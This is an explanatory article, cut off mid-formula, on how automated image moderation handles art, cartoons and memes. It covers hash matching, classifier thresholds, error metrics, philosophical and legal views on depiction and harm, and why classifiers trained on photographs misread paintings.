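# How artistic style, cartoons and memes mislead automated harm detection

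## How images are screened for harm

Social media platforms and image generators use automated systems to screen pictures for nudity, hate and violence. These systems make two opposite errors, and are prone to both when screening paintings, cartoons and jokes. Overblocking means removing, hiding or refusing an image that breaks no rule. For example, a museum might post an oil painting of a nude, with the painter's name and the opening hours in the caption, and a filter might remove it as pornography. Underblocking means leaving up or producing an image that does break a rule. For example, a filter might give a low score to a cartoon in which smiling villagers sweep a religious minority out of the gate with brooms, and leave it up. A laxer filter reduces overblocking but increases underblocking, and a stricter filter does the opposite.

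### Matching against known images

The checks differ from platform to platform. The better-documented ones include those of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Bluesky, a smaller network that publishes its moderation labels as a public stream. The check that needs the least computing power compares an image with pictures that moderators have already judged.

The platform computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each banned image and stores it in a match bank, which triggers automatic action on any new upload that matches. Keeping hashes saves space, and as Axios' *Meta shares a tool for spotting terrorist content* (2022) explains, it also spares a company the legal and ethical risk of storing the pictures themselves. One widely available method is PDQ, whose release to other companies Facebook announced in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet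 Safer* (2019). Roughly, PDQ averages the image down to a small grid, converts the grid into a mix of coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, and keeps 16 × 16 = 256 values. Each value above the median becomes a 1 and the rest become 0. The software compares two images by counting the bits that differ. Two copies of one photograph might differ in half a dozen bits, while two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128. The operator sets a maximum number of differing bits, and any pair within that limit counts as a match.

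The method tolerates small changes such as a watermark, but larger edits defeat it. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital-rights group, gives the example of text laid over the picture, which is how people make memes. A match bank also cannot detect a picture that nobody has entered, and it holds no information about who is posting or why. This missing context hardly matters for images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal almost everywhere whatever the purpose, but it matters a great deal for a photograph of a massacre, which a terrorist and a reporter may both post.

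In an example from Meta (2022), someone posts a false health headline, then a screenshot of it with a menu bar on top, then a version in which two changed words make the headline true. The system should match the screenshot but not the corrected version. A loose limit on the distance between images catches both, while a tight one may miss both. If an image is wrongly added to the matching database, the error recurs with every upload, as happened with a Colombian cartoon about police violence. In early 2022, Meta restored more than 413,000 items after a bug in its matching technology, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology.

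### Scores and thresholds

Screening new pictures requires a classifier, a model that gives an image a score or label for a category such as nudity or hate. Engineers train it on labelled examples, so its scores are least reliable on images unlike them, a problem called distribution shift.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. Bluesky sends each image to Hive, a commercial supplier, whose classifier returns scores between 0 and 1 for more than a hundred visual categories. A rule engine named Automod then turns the scores into labels. A self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the self-harm label, and a sexual-activity score of 0.90 or more triggers "porn". These cut-offs, or thresholds, discard much of the information in the scores. An image scoring 0.89 for sexual activity gets the same treatment under that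 rule as one scoring 0.10.

To find out what slips past, the researchers took 336 labelled posts and found, for each, the most similar unlabelled post in a pool of 40 million. Neither Bluesky nor their own run of Automod flagged 289 of these lookalikes. Two annotators judged 36 of the 289 unsafe. In 22 of the 36, a relevant score lay between 0.55 and the threshold. In the other 14, the classifier gave high scores to categories for which Automod has no rule at all. So the classifier had picked up something in every one of the 36, and the failure came in turning scores into decisions. (The public Automod code dates from April 2024 and Bluesky may have changed it since, though it reproduced 311 of the 336 original labels.)

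A threshold is a policy choice as much as a technical one. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would tune its filters to require "much higher confidence" before removing content (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). A high score need not lead to deletion. At Meta, a separate enforcement system takes the model's prediction and either deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a reviewer.

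### Reading a picture against a written policy

A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text, so a platform can give it the picture, the caption and the platform's own rules. These rules are long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words of moderation policy at Bluesky and 26,298 at Meta. The researchers gave several models either bare definitions of Bluesky's labels or the definitions plus detailed rules and exceptions. With only the definitions, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the detail roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged.

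Unlike a fixed list of scores, this step can take an exception for parody or journalism into account. In these tests, it still worked on one post at a time, without the surrounding conversation or any linked pages.

Speed is less of an obstacle than one might expect, at least for a small network. Gemma 4, an open model, processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy in its prompt. Bluesky's users posted 36.14 million images in November 2024 (Rodericks, 2025, *Bluesky 2024 Moderation Report*), or about 840 a minute. About seventeen copies of the model would have kept up with that average, ignoring peaks and video. Meta's users produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter, more than a million a minute, which is a good reason to keep running the checks that need less computation first.

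### Human review and appeal

A human reviewer can read the thread, recognise a local joke and look at what else the poster has written. But reviewers are slow and mostly look at posts that users or machines have flagged. The Center for Democracy & Technology worries that a reviewer who knows a post matched a banned image may lean towards removing it before looking at it.

Bluesky's public labels show the difference in speed between software and human moderators. Singh and colleagues found that half of all "porn" labels arrived within 5.5 seconds of the post. For "rude", which moderators apply by hand, the median was 8.4 days. The label "sexual-figurative", meant for drawings and other art with sexual themes, took a median of 10.8 days. Rodericks, who works on the platform's moderation, explains in a footnote that Bluesky had not managed to separate figurative images from the rest automatically,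 so artists appealed against the software's label and a moderator then corrected it. Moderators applied "sexual-figurative" 55,422 times in 2024, more than twice as often as any other label they applied by hand. Bluesky hides "porn" and shows "sexual-figurative" by default, so a drawing wrongly labelled "porn" stays out of most people's feeds until the appeal succeeds.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" in areas where the new systems have consistently outperformed the old ones in testing. Staff continue to write the policies and make the highest-risk decisions, and users can still appeal.

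Image generators run similar checks before a picture is posted. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI first refuses requests that it deems to break policy. A safety model then checks the text and images that go into the generator, and checks the finished picture before the user receives it. Unlike a platform's filter, this model has the user's description of the intended picture, but it has no information about where the picture will end up.

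### Counting the errors

Researchers measure a detector by comparing its flags with human judgements. Suppose people have judged 20 of 100 images harmful and the other 80 harmless, and the detector flags 18 of the 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Harmless | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

- The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that the classifier flags: 6/80, or 7.5%. It measures overblocking.
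- The false negative rate is the share of harmful images that it misses: 8/20, or 40%. It measures underblocking.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 12/18, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of harmful images that it catches: 12/20, or 0.60. Recall and the false negative rate always add up to 1.
- The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number from 0 to 1, using the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is 0.63.

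If a lower threshold makes the classifier catch 16 of the harmful images but also flag 20 harmless ones, recall rises to 0.80, precision falls to 0.44 and the false positive rate rises to 25%.

Precision also depends on how rare harm is. In a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, annotators judged only 27 unsafe. At the error rates in the table, a classifier would catch about 16 of those 27 and wrongly flag about 73 of the others, giving a precision of 0.18. Accuracy is even less useful here, because a filter that never flagged anything would be right 97.3% of the time.

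Platforms find precision easier to measure than recall because they only have to recheck what they removed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. The same report puts mistaken removals at less than 0.1% of all content, which is a smaller figure because it counts the same mistakes as a share of everything posted, not just of what Meta removed.

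In an outside evaluation of Bluesky, Singh and colleagues found a precision of 0.837 in 1,000 labelled posts and a recall of 0.222 in a random sample, where Bluesky had labelled 6 of the 27 unsafe posts. Both numbers are only rough guides. The labelled sample gave nine labels equal weight, although "porn", for which all 111 labels were correct, is by far the most common in practice. Many of the missed posts were rude or threatening, and Bluesky leaves such posts to people. Bluesky caught six of the ten unsafe posts in the categories it automates.

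Majumdar and colleagues report that the best vision-language model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 on random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's deployed system. The lead may be narrower, because they also report that Bluesky flagged 0.6% of the sample, or six posts, and its F1 would be 0.36 if all six flags were correct. Gemini's precision was 0.55, so nearly half of the posts it flagged were harmless, and a platform would want people to check its flags before acting on them.

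A better model can reduce missed violations and wrongful flags at the same time, which changing the decision threshold cannot do. *UNIVID* (2026) reports that a video-moderation system built around a vision-language model had 42.7% fewer missed violations and 37.0% fewer wrongful flags than the system it replaced.

### Content, depiction style and stance

To explain a detector's errors rather than just count them, it helps to separate three things the detector has to infer: content, depiction style and stance. Content is what the picture shows, such as a naked body, a wound or a group of people. Depiction style is how the picture shows it, such as in a photograph, oil painting, cartoon, sketch or anime. Stance is whether the maker or poster endorses, mocks, condemns, reports or teaches with the content. The museum's post has a naked body as its content, oil paint as its style and teaching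 as its stance. The villagers' cartoon shows an expulsion in a jolly style and endorses it.

Detectors misjudge art, cartoons and memes largely because they confuse an image's subject, style and message. A detector may score painted skin as if it were photographed, give a cartoon a low harm score for its bright colours and round faces regardless of its message, or treat any display of a hateful symbol as support for it.

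Photographs can also be mislabelled. Singh and colleagues found that Bluesky had put its self-harm label on posts in which users shared an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back to protest against the erasure of the history of slavery. The label was wrong about the content, since somebody else had inflicted the wounds, and it did not reflect the users' stance.

There is some direct evidence that stance is harder for models to judge than content. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke platform policies into small rules and tested ten vision-language models on 2,166 image-text pairs. Each rule concerns what is visible, the setting or audience, or the purpose of the post. Claude Opus 4.6 scored an F1 of 0.83 on visible content, 0.72 on setting and 0.67 on purpose. LLaVAGuard-7B, a small model trained specifically for image safety, had the highest score on visible content,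 0.84, but scored 0.36 on purpose.

Models also made mistakes when they were told an image's purpose. In one task, Lu and colleagues kept the image and text fixed and varied the stated audience and purpose, so that a medical or educational use could change the right answer. The best model judged every version correctly in only 35.4% of cases, compared with 84.2% for human experts. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

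## When a painted, drawn or joking picture counts as harmful

Lu and colleagues could mark a model's answer wrong because they had platform rules to check it against. People disagree about what the rules should be for paintings, cartoons and jokes, so they may also disagree about whether a removal was correct or overblocking. Much of the disagreement is about whether the harm in a picture lies in how somebody made it, in the message it spreads, or partly in its style. Four invented pictures help to compare these views.

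- The painted nude is an oil painting of a woman who agreed to pose. A museum posts it.
- The massacre cartoon shows round-cheeked soldiers shooting villagers under a smiling sun.
- The rat caricature shows members of an ethnic minority as rats in somebody else's pantry.
- The councillor drawing is an ink sketch of a real town councillor, naked and in a sexual pose. The artist worked from imagination and has never met her.

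### Harm in the making

On the making view, a drawing that used no real person is harmless. The argument has three premises:

1. A picture is harmful only if it injures somebody.
2. The injury happens while people are making the picture, for example when they force someone to pose.
3. Somebody who draws from imagination does nothing to anyone.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down parts of a 1996 law against sexual images that appear to show minors, whether or not any minor took part. The Court had upheld a ban on such images of real children twenty years earlier, in *New York v. Ferber*, but explained in 2002 that the earlier judgement rested on how the material was made, "not on what it communicated". The 1996 law also covered images that recorded no crime and had no victim. The 2002 ruling concerns what a government may punish, and a platform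 may have good reason to remove pictures that a government has to tolerate.

Premise 2 is the weak one. Even in *Ferber*, the Court counted a second injury besides the abuse, because the picture is a permanent record and its circulation continues to hurt the child. The problem is clearer with the drawing of the councillor, since nobody made her pose but her neighbours can recognise her. Most of her injury must come from publication, because she could tolerate a sketch that nobody else saw, though a defender of the making view could reply that drawing her likeness is already a way of using her. The groups that challenged the 1996 law seem to have found the point about publication persuasive. None of them contested the law's ban on altering pictures of identifiable children, according to the ACLU's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech*.

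Making art in a traditional medium can harm people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Erotic Art* gives Benvenuto Cellini's *Nymph of Fontainebleau*, a sixteenth-century bronze, as an example.

The making view is also hard to automate, because a detector rarely has information about how a picture was made. A photographic look used to be a fair clue that a real person had stood in front of a camera, but image generators have made it a poor one. The government raised a version of this problem in 2002, arguing that it had to ban both images made with real people and images made without them because investigators could not tell them apart. The justices rejected the argument. In a passage that the University of Virginia's *Free Speech* database reproduces, they wrote that lawful speech "does not become unprotected merely because it resembles" unlawful speech.

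### Harm in the message

The message view starts from the audience:

1. A picture does harm through what it declares about people, or through what it leads viewers to believe, want or do.
2. A painting and a photograph can spread the same message to the same viewers.
3. So style makes no difference to the harm.

Feminist philosophers have developed both halves of premise 1 in their criticism of pornography. Catharine MacKinnon and Rae Langton hold that some sexual images are themselves a harm because, like hate speech, they silence and subordinate women. Anne Eaton argues instead that pornography that makes inequality between men and women sexually exciting causes harm, by shaping its consumers' tastes in ways that hurt women in general. Neither argument requires the images to be photographs or film, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both apply to some erotic art. Researchers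 who test detectors often take the message view without arguing for it. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) do call it an open question whether unsafe content stays unsafe in artistic form, but they then judge content and intention regardless of form.

One objection is that a picture's subject does not determine its message. Theodore Gracyk points out that an artist may depict rape to protest against it. Helen Longino's earlier definition of pornography already allowed for this, since it covers degrading or abusive sexual material only if the material endorses the degradation. Her definition answers the objection, but it makes every verdict depend on stance, which the models in *RuleSafe-VL* were worst at judging.

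The causal half of premise 1 has a different problem. In *Ashcroft*, the government argued that computer-made images could lead to real abuse. The justices called the link "contingent and indirect" and said the harm depended on later crimes that might never happen. The same doubt applies to the massacre cartoon. One cartoon probably moves nobody to violence, and the effect of ten thousand is hard to trace to any one of them.

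Premise 2 is also weaker than it seems. If somebody redrew the massacre cartoon as a grim charcoal sketch, with the same soldiers and villagers, most viewers would now take it as a condemnation. The smiling sun in the original might celebrate the killing or parody a regime's propaganda. Either way, it is part of the message, so a moderator who ignores style also ignores evidence about stance.

### Harm that depends on style

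According to the style view, how much harm a picture does depends partly on how viewers take it, and style changes how they take it. The same scene can therefore do more harm in one style than in another. Style could affect harm in at least four ways, some increasing it and others reducing it.

Style can distance the viewer from the scene. Cain Todd argues that people who know a sexual picture is fictional only imagine desiring what it shows, whereas people watching a stripper feel real desire. If he is right, a painted nude is milder than a photograph of the same pose. Artists can also use style to ridicule people. An undoctored photograph cannot show a family as rats, so when a caricature does, most of the insult comes from the drawing style.

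A picture can also make harm look beautiful. Titian's *Rape of Europa* (1562) is a sumptuous painting of an abduction, and Eaton has examined it as a great work with a moral flaw. Critics tend to overlook such flaws because they treat art as above moral criticism. A respected style could make a degrading message stronger, since artists arguably have more authority than pornographers over how people see women.

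Finally, style can give the poster an excuse. When Japanese officials began to enforce the laws against shunga, sexually explicit woodblock prints, in the late nineteenth century, printmakers responded with landscape postcards that revealed a sexual scene when held up to the light. A person who posts the rat caricature and then says it is only a cartoon relies on a similar excuse.

The style view can't settle whether a picture is harmful until somebody decides which effect of style is strongest. Distance makes the massacre cartoon less upsetting than a photograph of a massacre, but its cuteness may make the killing easier to accept, and both could be true of the same viewer. Todd's argument is about people who engage with a picture as fiction, but people scrolling through a feed may not be doing that. Applying the view can also backfire, because if a platform treats drawings more leniently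 than photographs, people who want to post cruelty have a reason to draw it.

| | Making view | Message view | Style view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted nude | Harmless, since the model agreed | Harmless, unless it presents women as objects | Milder than a photograph, though prestige may hide sexism |
| Massacre cartoon | Harmless | Harmful if it celebrates the killing | Less shocking, but may make killing look acceptable |
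| Rat caricature | Harmless | Harmful if it endorses the comparison | Harmful largely because of how it is drawn |
| Councillor drawing | Harmless | Harmful, because it degrades her | Less deceptive than a fake photograph, still humiliating |

Under the making view, none of the four pictures is harmful, not even the caricature, which is a strong reason to doubt that the view is a complete account of harm. It is better at explaining why some photographs are unacceptable whatever their message. The message view works best for drawn and painted pictures, provided that style counts as evidence of the message. It still needs an addition to cover the councillor's case, because a lifelike fake would deceive people about her in a way that an ink sketch could not.

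### Whether art and pornography exclude each other

For nudity, a platform could try to avoid all this with a simpler rule: allow art and remove pornography. The rule works only if a picture cannot be both. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson argued in 2005 that it cannot, in six steps:

1. Erotic art aims centrally at aesthetic delight.
2. Pornography aims centrally at sexual arousal and release.
3. Aesthetic delight involves attention to the medium and manner of the picture, so the viewer treats the image as partly opaque.
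4. Sexual arousal of this kind excludes such attention, so the viewer looks through the image as if it were a window.
5. These two ways of looking are incompatible.
6. So nothing can be both erotic art and pornography, or at least nobody can coherently intend a picture as both.

In *Art or Porn*, Maes (2011) doubts the premises but concentrates on the last step. An artist can aim at two incompatible responses if they can come at different times, from different people or to different parts of the work. The director of *The Bourne Ultimatum* wanted audiences to be too absorbed to notice a long unbroken shot, but would presumably be pleased if they admired it on a second viewing. Teenagers may watch *Kill Bill* for the fights while critics watch it for the references to older films. A novelist may add two arousing chapters to an otherwise literary book. Maes concedes that the result might be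 less coherent, and so flawed as art, but it would still be art.

Maes also gives real examples, including shunga by Hokusai and Utamaro, drawings by Gustav Klimt and Egon Schiele, and photographs by Robert Mapplethorpe. Levinson had anticipated some of this and allowed that art can be "pornographic" in a weak sense, when it borrows the look of pornography without being made for arousal. That covers Jeff Koons's statuettes but not Schiele's drawings, many of which he made for male patrons to use as pornography. Levinson offered two replies. The first classes the drawings as unusually rewarding pornography, which means they are not art. The second credits Schiele with an artistic intention as strong as the pornographic one, but then the two intentions can coexist after all. Maes seems right that neither reply saves Levinson's argument.

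Levinson's conclusion is still plausible in a weaker form, that no viewer can take a picture in both ways at once. This is of little use to a moderator, who has to label the picture itself, however a viewer happens to take it at a given moment.

In 2009, Christy Mag Uidhir gave a different argument that pornography cannot be art. On this view, pornography succeeds if it arouses by any means, whereas art that aims to arouse succeeds only if it does so in a particular manner, so nothing can have both purposes. Maes replies that a work that arouses in the right manner meets both conditions. Mag Uidhir's reasoning would also imply that no salt cellar can be art, although Cellini's salt cellar is a famous work of art.

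Other proposed contrasts do not fare much better:

- Roger Scruton holds that pornography dwells on anatomy while erotic art suggests, and draws attention to the face. Much shunga is as explicit as a pornographic magazine.
- Kenneth Clark thought that art invites contemplation and stops being art when it prompts action. Delacroix's *Liberty Leading the People* is a call to action.
- Many art historians call art complex and pornography one-dimensional. *Thérèse Philosophe*, a pornographic novel of 1748, sets out a materialist metaphysics by way of its sex scenes.
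- Levinson (1998), in *Erotic art*, an earlier encyclopedia entry, held that pornography has no artistic intent and aims to degrade its subject. Feminist pornography puts consent and mutual pleasure at its centre, and some celebrated paintings objectify the women in them.
- A definition might rest on the maker's intention to arouse. Rea, in *What Is Pornography*, imagines a woman who has an explicit photograph taken for her husband. She intends it to arouse, but it would be odd to call her a producer of pornography.

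These counterexamples show that the contrasts fail as strict definitions. They could still work as rules of thumb, because most pornography is formulaic and most museum nudes are not. Eaton, who traces the distinction to class, gives a historical reason to use them cautiously. Eaton argues that erotic pictures in sixteenth-century Italy became unacceptable less because of how explicit they were than because printing had made them available to people outside the elite. Posting a gallery painting online changes its audience in a similar way.

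Detector tests should therefore use separate labels for "art" and "sexually explicit", since a picture can be both. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, rely on the prototypes. They acknowledge that any such criterion oversimplifies, but they treat all artistic nudity as safe, so every flag on an artwork in their data counts as a false positive. Some of those flags would be correct on a platform that bans explicit drawings.

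### Where the law draws the line

Legislators have had to choose between these views, and they have chosen differently for different kinds of image.

In the United States, *Ashcroft* left two main grounds for banning a sexual picture. Either a real child was involved in making it, or it is obscene under the test from *Miller v. California* (1973). A work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, is patently offensive by community standards and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The justices stressed that one explicit scene does not settle the merit of a work, and the challengers had warned that the 1996 law could reach films such as *Traffic* and *Lolita*. A classifier that receives only one panel of a graphic novel cannot judge the work as a whole, as the test requires.

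Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower provision, the U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*. It is still in force, expressly includes any "drawing, cartoon, sculpture, or painting", and applies even if the child does not exist. Artistic style is therefore no defence, though artistic value can be. One branch of the offence requires the picture to be obscene. The other covers a shorter list of acts and requires only that the picture lack serious value, which is one part of the *Miller* test. In *United States v. Handley* (2008), a federal trial court in Iowa held that this second branch was unconstitutional, but the ruling does not bind other courts.

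British law goes further. Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess certain pornographic and obscene images of children, including imaginary ones. The section was written for drawings, cartoons and computer graphics, and it excludes photographs and images that look like photographs because older laws already cover them. A picture counts as pornographic if the only reasonable assumption is that it was made solely or mainly for sexual arousal, which is close to Levinson's second step. There is no separate defence of artistic merit.

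For sexual images of real adults, American federal law makes realism the test. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate image of an identifiable person that somebody made by technological means and that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish from an authentic one. Publishing such an image of an adult without consent can bring up to two years in prison if three further conditions hold:

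- The person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
- What it shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The publication causes harm, or the publisher intends it to.

The councillor's ink sketch is not a digital forgery, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph. If the artist used an image generator to turn it into a lifelike picture and published the result, the Act could apply.

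The idea is older than the Act. Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented in *Ashcroft* partly because he read the 1996 law as aimed at computer images "virtually indistinguishable" from real children, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Supreme Court strikes down portions of virtual child porn law* (2002). The U.S. Congress' *S. 1837*, a related bill that the Senate has passed, uses the same test and adds that neither the surrounding context nor a label, such as a caption reading "parody", exempts a lifelike image.

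A realism test is fairly easy to apply and allows caricature, but it works better for deception than for humiliation. A crude cartoon of the councillor could make her life in a small town miserable without fooling anyone.

The Act sets a looser test for removal. A platform must take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. This part of the Act refers to "intimate visual depictions" and does not repeat the realism test. It also protects platforms from liability for removing material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. So a platform that receives a complaint about a painted nude of a recognisable person has a legal reason to remove it and little legal reason to keep it up. The removal duty has been in force since May 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)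 sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America (2026). In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC invites people to report platforms that miss the deadline.

Minnesota has tried to ban "nudification" technology, which produces fake nudes from pictures of clothed people. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has sued to block the law. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns the apps but considers the law far too broad.

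The European Union's AI Act requires deepfakes to be disclosed and leaves bans on content to other laws. Under Article 50, which the Act as adopted in 2024 set to apply from August 2026, people who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must say that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, so an obvious cartoon falls outside it. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the maker must still disclose it but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. Applying this lighter rule to satire still requires a person or a detector to recognise the satire.

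### What platform rules say about drawings and paintings

Platforms can be stricter than the law, and their rules mix the three views. Meta has long allowed photographs of paintings and sculptures that show nude figures, but its restrictions on sexual activity also cover digitally created images, with exceptions for educational, humorous and satirical posts. Its ban on sexualizing children includes drawings and fictional characters.

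These rules allow the museum's nude. A digital picture in the style of an oil painting is harder to judge, because on a screen it can look exactly like a photograph of a canvas. A classifier that receives only the image cannot check the caption or look up the artist, as a moderator can.

Bluesky gives more weight to style. By default, it shows a sexual drawing labeled "sexual-figurative" but hides a photograph of the same scene.

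Rules on hate tend to follow the message view. OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E, which Qu and colleagues used as their standard, counted "comparing certain groups to animals/objects" as hate, and that definition did not distinguish drawings from photographs. The rat caricature clearly breaks such a rule. But a newspaper might reprint the same picture, with the opposite stance, to show readers what a racist party has been distributing. A rule that mentions only the comparison gives a moderator no way to tell the newspaper's post from the party's.

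## Why detectors trained on photographs misread other kinds of picture

A detector has to recognise what a picture shows before it can apply a rule about nudity or hate. Many detectors recognise things less well in paintings and drawings than in photographs, because their developers trained them mostly on photographs. This is a case of distribution shift, and much of the evidence about it comes from harmless pictures of horses, cats and bicycles.

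### How a change of style upsets a classifier

An image classifier learns to detect nudity from thousands of labelled pictures. A training program adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its scores fit the labels. Any visual pattern that helps to separate the labels can gain weight, even if a person would think it irrelevant. In photographs of naked people, several patterns nearly always appear together, such as the fine texture of skin, its colour, the way light falls on it and the outline of the body. All of them predict the label, so training does not force the classifier to rely on the outline, which is the pattern most likely to appear in a drawing as well.

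An invented classifier with three cues shows what can go wrong. Each cue runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (strong), and the classifier computes:

z = 3 × skin texture + 2 × skin colour + 1 × body outline − 3

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

It flags any picture that scores 0.80 or more.

| Picture | Texture | Colour | Outline | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a nude | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | Yes |
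| Oil painting of the same nude, with visible brushstrokes | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.55 | No |
| Flat cartoon of the same nude, with green skin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | No |
| Smoothly painted bowl of peaches | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.82 | Yes |

The brushstrokes remove most of the skin texture, so the painting's score falls below the threshold. The cartoon loses the skin colour as well. The peaches are wrongly flagged because their soft surface and warm tones resemble skin. A threshold of 0.50 would catch the painting but still miss the cartoon and flag the peaches.

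Real networks have millions of weights, so their cues are harder to identify, but they can make the same two errors. A violence detector that depends on the colour of blood could miss a black-ink print of a massacre and flag a picture of spilled red paint.

Style can also affect whether an image is allowed. Meta's rules allow a painted nude but might not allow a photograph of the same pose. A classifier that recognised naked bodies equally well in every style would catch more explicit drawings, but it would also flag more museum paintings unless it recognised the style too. Making recognition less dependent on style therefore mainly reduces underblocking, and on its own it could increase overblocking.

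### Recognising the same object in photographs and in art

People can recognise a train in a blurry Turner painting, a child's drawing or the silhouette on a road sign. Computer-vision researchers call the difficulty of getting software to do the same the cross-depiction problem. Cai, Corradi and colleagues (2015), in *The Cross-Depiction Problem*, collected pictures of 50 kinds of object, about half of them photographs and half artworks. They trained several recognition methods on 30 pictures of each object and tested them on the rest. Three of the methods give a good idea of the range:

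| Method | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained on photographs, tested on art |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of small local patterns | 84% | 44% |
| Convolutional neural network | 97% | 73% |
| Graph of an object's parts and their positions | 85% | 83% |

A convolutional neural network, the leading design at the time, applies layers of small learned filters to an image. It was easily the best method on photographs, but the graph beat it on art. The graph stores how an object's parts are arranged, and most artists keep that arrangement even when they change everything else. Training on photographs was part of the network's problem, because when the researchers trained it on artworks instead, it recognised 89% of the other artworks.

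Finding people was harder than naming objects. In a second collection of pictures, covering 43 styles, a network trained on photographs located people with an average precision of 26 out of 100. Further training on artworks raised this to 40, which is still poor.

To explain the drop, Cai and colleagues compressed the raw pixels of each picture to four numbers and measured the distances between pictures. In 67% of comparisons, photographs and artworks of the same object were further apart, on average, than pictures of two different objects in the same style. A drawn horse might therefore be closer to a drawn dog than to a photographed horse. Raw pixels are a crude basis for comparison, but better measures of distance may not be enough. *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations* (2019) tested more sophisticated ones and attributed the problem to the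 features that networks extract from images.

### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested which features cause these misreadings by making images in which shape and texture conflict. They used software to give one object the surface of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed 1,280 of these images to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures, most of them photographs.

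ResNet-50, a popular network, labelled the elephant-skinned cat an Indian elephant with 64% confidence. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, shape accounted for 95.9% among people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other networks.

The networks had probably learned to use texture because texture was enough for the task. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, far too small to contain an animal's outline, still included the right label in its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures.

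Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the whole of ImageNet, giving each picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the object. The ordinary ResNet-50 had the right answer in its top five for 92.9% of the original pictures but only 16.4% of the repainted ones. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures reached 79.0% on them and 82.6% on the originals, which it had never trained on. It also classified 81% of the hybrids by shape rather than texture. The network's design therefore allowed it to use shape, but the original training pictures had never required it to.

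*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the explanation. The researchers point out that the hybrids had the second object's texture across the background as well as on the object, which gave the networks more texture than shape to work with. Participants answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. A network might also prefer texture when it conflicts with shape, yet not depend on it in ordinary pictures.

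Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They removed texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping edges. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into squares and shuffling them, using a 3 × 3 grid to break up the overall outline and a 6 × 6 grid to break up smaller parts too.

| | Texture smoothed | Overall shape shuffled | Local shape shuffled |
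|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | | | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer network | | | 65% |
| People | | | 76% |

Each figure is a share of that model's accuracy on the untouched pictures. The older network depended most on local shape, meaning small pieces of contour such as an ear or a wheel rim. Modern training removed much of that dependence, and the models that came closest to people were trained on pictures paired with text.

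The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. If smoothing away texture lowers a network's accuracy by only a fifth, missing texture can't fully explain why ResNet-50 did so badly on the repainted pictures. Another likely reason is that a painted style bends edges and adds misleading patterns. Both studies found that older networks relied heavily on small details, which are what painters and cartoonists change most. Neither study tested harmful images, so extending their findings from cats to nudity or violence is an inference.

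### What training on captions changed

In 2021, OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them online. Several of the safety classifiers described below are built on it. CLIP has one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a text. Training takes a batch of N pictures with their captions and pulls each picture towards its own caption and away from the others. For picture i, the quantity to minimise is:

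−log [ exp(s_ii) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_iN)) ]

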